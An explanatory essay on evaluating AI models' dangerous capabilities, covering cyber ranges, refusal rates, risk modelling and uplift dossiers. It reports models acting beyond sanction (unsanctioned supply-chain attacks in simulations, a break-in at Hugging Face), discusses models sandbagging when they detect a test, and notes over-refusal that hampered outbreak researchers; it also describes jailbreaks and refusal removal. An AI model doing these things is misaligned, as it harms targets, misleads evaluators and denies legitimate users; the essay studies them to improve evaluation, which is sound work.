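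A real attacker would have to get around the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain access to a network, and evade its defenders or finish before they can stop the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gains initial access one time in five and gets past a security team one time in ten. If the model scores 100% on the range and always succeeds at the steps in between, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 1 × 0.1, or 2%. With the same score, the chance is 20% against an organisation with no security team.

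The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test is easier than an attack on a well-run company because it has no defenders, but the network's strong security may make it harder than an attack on a careless one.

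Cost also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. At that price, computing costs would do little to discourage repeated attempts. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it noted that a person guiding the model could improve the results.

### When a low score is misleading

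Evaluators can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power, as AISI's tests show. For its separate hacking tasks, AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. AISI reports that without the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who saw only the limited result for that task would have concluded that the model could not solve it reliably.

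It may also be hard to tell from a failed run which ability the model lacks. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range about attacking industrial control systems. AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in an ordinary computer network before reaching those systems. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters because better software around the model might fix the planning problem.

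AISI also acknowledged in that study that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance, whereas a determined user might.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Test problems often look artificial, with a neatly stated goal, an invented company and an answer that a program can check. A model that detects this may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might perform below its ability, for instance because its training rewarded it for appearing harmless. More effort or computing power won't reliably solve this, because the model already has the ability and isn't using it.

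Evaluators can disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the score with the original, or train the model on similar tasks to see whether its performance suddenly jumps. A higher score would suggest that the original was too low. If neither method raises the score, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises both the original test and the disguised one may do equally badly on each.

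### Can a test show that a model is safe?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but if it fails, somebody else might still get the model to do it with a better prompt, better tools or more time.

Epoch AI seems to take the opposite view from Krueger. It regards a low score on biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as very hard to interpret. The two views are compatible because they concern different inferences. Krueger is concerned with inferring capability from a score, where a low score is weak evidence because the evaluators may have missed something. Epoch AI doubts that harm can be inferred from capability, because other obstacles may still stop the actor even if the model can do everything in the test. Krueger's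 claim is therefore too generous to tests in one respect, since a high score can show that a model has a capability, but a threat model is needed to show that the capability is dangerous.

Developers can still reply that failure on a strictly easier task supports ruling out success on the harder one. A model that can't break into a small, undefended network, even with its safeguards off and a large budget, is unlikely to break into a well-defended one.

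The reply depends on the test being easier than the dangerous task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but this can't rule out attacks on real companies, because many of them may be less secure than the range. A test that is easier for people may also not be easier for a model. AISI points out that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. A model that fails a task that takes a human expert ten minutes may still complete one that takes ten hours, unless the longer task requires the shorter one. The most convincing easier test is therefore a necessary part of the dangerous task, or the same task with obstacles removed.

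A model that fails a task a few times may still succeed occasionally, which would be enough for an attacker who can run it repeatedly. If the threat model includes such an attacker, evaluators need more attempts before they can rule out the capability.

If a model repeatedly fails a much easier task, despite a serious effort to help it succeed, it is much less likely to have the dangerous capability. Krueger is right that no test proves a model is safe, but a developer doesn't need proof to decide whether to release one. This argument becomes weaker as models improve, because they fail fewer easy tasks.

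### Turning scores into estimates of harm

A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, but an analyst can try to calculate the harm it implies. SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method for doing so. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers' safety frameworks for setting limits on capabilities without measuring the risk those capabilities create. A developer can therefore add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold without knowing how much they reduce the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

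The method has six steps. First, analysts choose representative scenarios, each defined by the actor, the target and the means of attack. Second, they divide each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Third, they estimate these factors for a world with little or no use of AI. Fourth, they choose indicators such as benchmark scores. Fifth, they ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score. Finally, they combine the estimates into a range for the total annual damage.

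The simplest calculation adds a figure for damage to the four-step example. Fifty attempts a year, with a 0.02 chance of success and $10 million of damage per success, give an expected $10 million in damage a year. Experts provide ranges as well as single figures, so the analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed a given amount.

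*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios using two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of the time than without AI. The increase did not come mainly from any one of the four factors. A hacking test covers at most the chance of completing an attack, but AI may also raise the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage from each attack.

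#### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

The finding that seven of nine scenarios became riskier summarises judgements rather than observed crimes. Nine cyber security experts gave estimates, but for only one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used AI models to play the part of experts, and one human expert checked their figures for implausible values. The AI models predicted less total risk than the human experts did and were more certain of their answers. The team has not shown whose estimates were closer to the truth.

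The human experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The method's estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, where developers need them most. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Multiplying several uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose three factors could each be three times higher or lower than the best estimate. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, and under common statistical assumptions the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 6.7. But experts read the same reports and may share the same mistaken beliefs. If they do, their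 errors won't cancel out, and a simulation that treats the errors as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers show where experts disagree and can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no such increase occurs, someone can find the faulty estimate. If a developer says only that an AI model might "significantly" increase risk, no one can check the claim. Predictions are easier to check for common crimes such as online fraud than for biological attacks, which are so rare that a badly wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades.

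For now, the method is more useful for deciding what to investigate than whether to release a model. Evaluators needn't put much effort into measuring a factor if varying it across its full range hardly changes the estimated damage. If the estimate changes 100-fold, they should study that factor next, even if no existing benchmark covers it.

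## Why a refusal does not show that a model is safe

A refusal shows only that one version of a model, with certain safeguards in place, declined one request in one wording. The model may still be able to do what it refused to do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model that the company released in August 2025, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

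A refusal also leaves open whether users can get useful help in some other way, and whether the model will still refuse next month.

### Help and harm that refusals do not stop

A model may refuse a request and then answer the same request in a different form. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle" for this reason. Models can also refuse inconsistently when nobody disguises the requests. AISI found models that refused some malicious requests in a category of misuse and answered others directly. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a refusal rate holds for requests they didn't test.

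Users can also get help with a harmful project through a series of harmless-looking requests. A student might have a good reason to ask any one of them, so the model has no grounds to refuse. It could turn down every openly malicious request and still contribute a great deal to the project. Developers can look for suspicious patterns across a user's whole history, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define such patterns without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research. A user may also take a refused request to another company's model.

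Users of an openly released model can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring and, as AISI reports, cheaply remove its refusals. Someone who steals a private model's weights can do the same. A company that keeps its weights private therefore still needs to know what the model could do without refusals, because its security may not prevent a theft.

Safeguards also change after a test. AISI took six hours to develop an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The version the public received may therefore take longer than six hours to defeat. A developer can also weaken safeguards after a test, for instance by relaxing a filter that has been blocking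 legitimate users. Even if the developer changes nothing, somebody may find a new way past the safeguards.

Finally, a model can only refuse if somebody asks it for something harmful, so even a perfect record of refusing malicious users is no evidence about what an agent will do on its own initiative. Nobody asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, for example. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

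### Ten answers in a thousand

A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would still answer about 10 out of every 1,000. How much those answers matter depends partly on their content. All ten might repeat textbook material, or one might contain the only detail the actor lacked.

How much protection a 99% refusal rate gives also depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each has its own 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get one. The refusal rate would also be 99% if the 1,000 attempts were 100 different requests, each sent ten times, and the model always answered one of them and always refused the other 99. In that case, repeating a refused request would never help, and the one the model answers would succeed on the first try.

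A low success rate can protect much more when users who keep trying are likely to be detected and banned. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an answer and a 5% chance of getting the user banned, the user has a one-in-six chance of getting an answer before the ban. A user who needs three answers has one chance in 216. These figures assume that a ban is final, and a user who can go through ten accounts has an 84% chance of getting at least one answer.

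If a model refuses all 1,000 requests in a test, its true rate of answering could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 answers per million similar requests. Adversaries also choose requests they expect to work, so their success rate may be higher than the rate on a standard set.

### Testing capability with refusals removed

If a released model completes 2% of a set of dangerous proxy tasks, it may be unable to do the others, or it may be refusing them. Suppose the developer tests a version without refusals. If that version completes 3%, the model's lack of ability provides most of the protection, and would still do so if somebody stole the weights. If it completes 60%, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards.

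Refusals can hide a capability, so evaluators measure capability on versions of a model with refusals reduced or removed, often called "helpful-only" models. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests without the usual safeguards and still described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Removing refusals doesn't guarantee a model's best performance, which may also depend on further training, better tools or whether the model recognises the test.

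#### OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss

Refusals were especially poor evidence that gpt-oss was safe because OpenAI planned to publish its weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether adversaries could train the larger model further until it reached OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber security. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

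Wallace and colleagues acted as an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first produced a version that almost never refused but kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking.

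The biology training substantially improved the model's results, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

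The hacking training achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there was no hidden capability to uncover, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 finished any of the five simulated networks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the extra training. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other open models the same training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

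This is much better evidence than a refusal rate because it addresses what an adversary could do after changing the model. But the team acknowledged that its training data was limited and its tools simple, so a real adversary might get more capability out of the model. The High threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to novices, but the assessment relied on benchmarks and included no trial with novices. It also depended on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High.

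#### What has followed since

The assessment reflected a single point in time, and the other available models soon changed. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same with GPT-5 and later with the GPT-5.6 family, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cyber security. GPT-6 Astra has since solved Zero Energy, a much harder cyber range than the ones gpt-oss failed to solve.

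In December 2025 AISI estimated from outside data that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for biology, anyone can by now download a model comparable to those OpenAI first treated as High. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach that level, and that a series of releases could get there without any single large step. They thought developers would need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards particular tasks. gpt-oss also remains available, and people can train it with later and better methods than the ones OpenAI tried in 2025.

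### Testing safeguards on the system people use

Ordinary users use a system with its safeguards on, so a test without refusals can't show how much help they will get. Developers therefore need to test that system separately, with the same filters, monitoring and account rules that users will encounter.

Testers can also examine safeguards individually. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI helpful-only versions of its models and switching off selected safeguards. If one filter provides nearly all the protection, the complete system may perform very well in tests until that filter fails.

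There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. Testers have mostly measured how much effort it takes to defeat these safeguards. They look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of malicious requests to a given model.

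By December 2025, AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

That improvement did not extend to everything. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards either. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a general science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The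 strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mainly on the work its developer puts into them, so a good result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

The research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find an attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results for four models. The weakest cost $58 to defeat in every field tested, and another cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

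FAR.AI cautions that the last result does not prove safety, and other evidence supports this. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result because FAR.AI tried only a selection of attacks.

Both kinds of measurement can be interpreted only in relation to a specific threat actor. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat may stop a novice, who AISI expects would need far longer, but it would hardly hinder a state programme. Finding a weakness also takes more effort than reusing a known one. AISI's 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, so the effort needed to defeat a safeguard can fall sharply once somebody publishes a method, and rise again when the developer fixes the weakness.

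### The case for refusals

Refusals can still prevent some misuse, because people who would misuse a model differ in skill and persistence, and many may give up early. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Digital Trends summarises, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. A refusal may be enough to stop someone who is curious, angry or acting on impulse. Tests by determined experts give little evidence about such people, so these tests probably understate how much casual misuse refusals prevent.

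A refusal delays more persistent users and creates a chance to detect them. It works best with other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological misuse groups these by whether they limit the model's capability (for example, by removing dangerous material from its training data), shape its behaviour, monitor its use or control who has access. Firms that make DNA to order can also screen what their customers ask for.

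Several imperfect safeguards can be strong together. If three safeguards each miss one harmful attempt in ten and their failures are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the same attempts get past every safeguard, one in ten still gets through. Screening DNA orders is valuable partly because it checks the order rather than the conversation, so a request that gets past the model's safeguards may still lead to an order that screening flags.

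Removing dangerous knowledge during training would leave a model with less to refuse, but the evidence so far that this works is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as the company's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. AISI mentions early evidence that removing harmful data can prevent a model from learning a dangerous capability while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

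AISI's main argument for safeguards is that they give society time to strengthen its defences. Strong protection on the most capable and widely used systems delays the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to find. This seems right, but the delay may be short. If open models catch up within four to eight months and their users can remove the refusals, a government that needs two years to improve its defences will not be ready in time.

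### When an answer does no harm and a refusal does

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the U.S. Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Safeguards intervened on all four, but the investigators still obtained usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). However, not every harmful-looking answer proves that a model is dangerous.

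The tests are good evidence that initial refusals do not stop a persistent user, but weaker evidence of harm. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but investigators had assembled them partly from outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the information was wrong and that GAO did not assess whether a real attack would succeed. GAO also did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet search, so its tests could not measure uplift. AISI gives a similar warning about its own results, because a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

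The companies' replies need the same careful reading. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but the report did not independently verify this. The replay also used requests that investigators had written for an older model, whereas a real user would adapt their requests to the new one.

Refusing more often reduces some of these risks but also hinders legitimate work. Claude's restrictions reportedly hampered researchers at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives have hesitated to block biology questions on a large scale because people in public health and drug development rely on the answers.

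When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions in a month, 100 of them malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious questions and only 1% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 95 malicious questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may still be worthwhile if one of the 95 would have contributed to a mass-casualty attack and most of the legitimate users lose only a few minutes. It is much harder to justify if the malicious questions could be answered in any library and some of the blocked users were trying to contain an outbreak. The developer needs the threat model to tell these situations apart, and may be able to reduce the disruption to legitimate work by giving verified researchers fuller access.

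Scale AI designed its FORTRESS benchmark to measure both how often a model complies with malicious requests and how often it wrongly refuses benign ones. A developer that publishes only the first figure can lower it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

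## What an uplift dossier contains

An uplift dossier puts a developer's evidence about a model in one file, so that someone outside the teams that gathered it can check whether it supports the developer's conclusion. The evidence may include benchmark scores, results from a trial with human participants and a refusal rate, which different teams may have obtained from slightly different versions of the model.

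The closest thing to a guide for writing a dossier is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025. It covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so a dossier that also includes human trials and safeguard tests has to cover more. The dossier needs eleven items, and leaving out any of them makes a particular mistake easier to make.

### The claim, the model and the baseline

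The dossier opens with a claim and the threat model it belongs to. The claim should be specific enough for a trial to contradict, such as that access to the model raises the share of novices who complete a certain step by less than ten percentage points. "The model is safe in biology" is too vague for any test result to contradict.

Under STREAM, developers describe the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the AI capability that worries them. They also state which scores would count as strong evidence, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, but a higher score only leads to more testing, because the test is much easier than laboratory work.

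The second item is the exact version of the model and the access the testers had. Developers often test a model before they finish training it, and the version they release may be more capable. If the two differ, STREAM requires an estimate of the gap. Testers also record which safeguards were on. They can't assume that a model scores higher without safeguards, because one OpenAI model did better with them on two chemical and biological tests. The training that removed its refusals may have damaged its abilities. Access matters most for outside testers. A team with three days and no way to switch off the filters may find little, so readers need to know these limits before they treat the result as reassuring.

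The baseline entry records what people achieved without the model and under what conditions. If evaluators give experts too little time and no reward for doing well, the experts score badly and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Developers who follow STREAM therefore report how many people took part, their qualifications, and how much time, help and pay they had. Where a human baseline would be illegal, too expensive or uninformative, developers explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds that a panel of experts has agreed on.

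### Tasks, participants and elicitation

For each task, the developer names the step of the threat chain that the task represents and describes how the task differs from that step. Otherwise readers can't tell whether ten results cover ten steps or the same step ten times. An example question with its answer often explains a task better than a page of description, and the developer can redact the sensitive parts. The developer should also say whether the example is typical, since it could otherwise pick an unusually hard question to make the test look demanding.

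The entry on participants helps readers judge how far a result applies. Researchers experienced in uplift studies told the STREAM team that practical constraints may lead organisations to recruit their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. Employees of an AI company may use models more skilfully than the actor would, and people with a clearance may know more about the subject. Participants who know each other may also share answers. In a laboratory they may share equipment, so one person's contaminated workspace can ruin several people's samples. In either case, the participants' results are no longer independent, and the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

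Elicitation concerns both the model and the people using it. For the model, the dossier lists the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing limits and any further training. STREAM gives another invented example, in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but 63.7% when testers improve the software around it, raise its limits and keep the best of five answers. If the threshold were 60%, the model would pass it only under the second set of conditions.

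The dossier describes any training participants receive in how to use AI. If only the group with the model receives training, the lessons may also teach them some biology, and the researchers would then credit the model with what the instructor taught. Giving both groups the same lessons avoids this.

### Results, safeguards and contrary evidence

A dossier needs to give raw counts, the number of runs and a confidence interval for its results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so if a second model scores 87, that is poor evidence that it is better.

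McCaslin and colleagues expect the highest score to be informative as well as the mean, because an average can hide the most worrying result. If people mark the answers, the dossier reports how often they agreed. If an AI model marks them, the developer should compare its marks with those of experts, because AI markers sometimes favour answers from their own model family.

Safeguard tests go under a separate heading so that readers don't mistake a model's refusal for an inability. The entry records the version of the safeguards, the requests, the testers' skill and hours, and any changes since the test.

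A developer that has run twenty tests can make a model look safer by describing only the five most reassuring. The dossier therefore includes results that count against its conclusion, tests the developer abandoned, and disagreements within the team. STREAM also requires developers to say when there was no disagreement, since silence could mean either that everyone agreed or that the company left out the dissent. STREAM gives the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

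### Limits, conclusion and expiry date

An entry on limits should be specific enough to change how readers use the result. "Further research is needed" is too general because it is true of every study. If no participant had more than two weeks to practise, the entry should include that fact so readers know not to apply the result to an actor who has a year.

The conclusion explains how much each piece of evidence contributed to it. An author and a reviewer who had no part in the tests both sign it, because people are bad at finding errors in their own work. STREAM also has developers report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which at some companies has been only days or hours.

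The dossier needs an expiry date because users find better ways to get results from a model over time, and the baseline changes. STREAM does not include an expiry date for conclusions, but it calls for developers to predict how much performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open model. A developer that expects its model to reach a threshold within four months should not sign a conclusion that is valid for a year.

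### How STREAM works

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what developers report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How they wrote and checked the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores with a measure of uncertainty |
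| Baseline performance | 5 | How experts scored, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 can apply to a single evaluation. For instance, three apply only if people mark the answers, and three others apply only if an AI model does.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a set of further details. A report earns half a point if it includes everything in the minimum, a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details, and otherwise nothing. Assessors score each evaluation separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they score once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report inadequate for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full marks on any criterion. Only information in the report itself counts,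 so a developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

The three-page template turns these criteria into a form. Developers fill in one part once for the whole report, giving the threat models, model versions, usual elicitation methods and overall conclusion, and the other part separately for each evaluation. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and still get credit if that body vouches for it in the report.

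STREAM gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, in an appendix, and does not cover red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise it as evaluation methods improved. Version 1 was still the latest in October 2025, when three of them used it to assess published reports.

### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti assessed the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The scores in the table apply to particular evaluations, not to each company as a whole.

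| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by some evaluation in the three reports, and eight of those were met fully, so a company could have improved its report a good deal by copying its competitors. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

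Such gaps can change how a reader understands the results. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is too favourable to the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

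OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in a format where the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

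None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out examples and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons. Redaction and outside checks would address much of that concern. Security is a weaker reason for leaving out the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how many, or which combination, the model would have to cross before the company judged the risk to be higher.

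The assessment has its own weaknesses. All three assessors had helped write the standard. Two of them usually scored each evaluation separately before the group settled any differences, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. The scores also leave out trials with people, so Anthropic got no credit for describing one. The companies' safety teams did have a chance to object.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so most other companies probably did worse. They also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the 2025 scores may no longer describe what the same companies publish in 2026.

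### Evidence from outside the company

A company that writes its own dossier has a stake in its conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. How much their work adds depends on what they could test and who controlled their report.

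The AI Evaluator Forum is a group for organisations that evaluate AI independently, and its launch programme listed speakers from SecureBio and RAND. According to SecureBio, which helped develop the forum's AEF-1 standard, the standard mainly requires evaluators to have enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, control their own analysis, publish their methods and results, and protect sensitive information.

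SecureBio has described how it works with developers. It asks for a version of the model close to the public release and another without filters or safety training. If it considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

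SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these and on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

SecureBio's work in 2026 includes pre-release assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. A dossier on either model should state which versions SecureBio tested, because an evaluator that asks for an unfiltered model may not receive one. SecureBio publishes its own reports where it considers disclosure appropriate, so if there is no report, it may still have assessed the model and found something worrying.

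The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises all evaluators, including developers, to be open by default about a test's purpose, its method, the exact system tested and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest, but to share some sensitive details only with governments or the developer. The purpose includes the kind of use the test represents, such as someone asking a question once or asking it in hundreds of different ways.

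The institute also warns about errors that a confidence interval doesn't account for. Suppose an AI model counts refusals and regularly mistakes cautious but useful answers for refusals. More questions would narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Evaluators can find such errors by having people check a sample of the answers, and the dossier should state how many they checked.

### An invented specimen

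The following dossier is invented and much shorter than a real one would be. It concerns one step in a threat model about novices.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Access to Model A raises novices' success at the third step by less than 10 percentage points. The team set this limit before the trial. |
| Model and access | Final version before refusal training, with no filters |
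| Baseline | Internet search without AI tools |
| Task | A safe laboratory procedure that needs the same manual skills as the third step |
| Participants | 200 adults with no laboratory experience, 100 in each group, assigned at random |
| Elicitation | Two weeks of access, after both groups took the same course on using AI |
| Results | 6 of 100 succeeded without the model and 15 of 100 with it, a difference of 9 points (95% interval 0.6 to 17.4) |
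| Safeguard tests | The public version refused all 500 requests in a fixed set. No expert tried to defeat the safeguards. |
| Contrary evidence | The model scores higher than experts on a troubleshooting benchmark. One team member thought two weeks was too short. |
| Limits | One step only, with no trained participants and no test of access to materials |
| Conclusion and sign-off | The trial does not establish the claim. Signed by the evaluation lead and an outside statistician. Expires in six months, or earlier if a better tool for this step appears. |

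The estimated increase of 9 points is below the limit of 10, but the interval extends to 17.4 points, so the data are compatible with an increase well above the limit. They are also compatible with an increase of one or two points. The trial therefore can't establish whether the uplift is ten points or more, and the estimate alone isn't enough to conclude that the model passed. The developer's release policy has to cover inconclusive results like this.

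The trial gives some evidence that the model helped these novices with this task, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because the interval only just excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, often used for small counts, gives about a 6% probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the model had no effect. This is just above the usual 5% limit for significance. A team that chose its test after seeing the data could therefore report the result as significant or not, so the dossier should record when the team chose the test.

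Participants were 2.5 times as likely to succeed with the model, but that ratio on its own would sound alarming and suggest more precision than the trial achieved, since its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 6.

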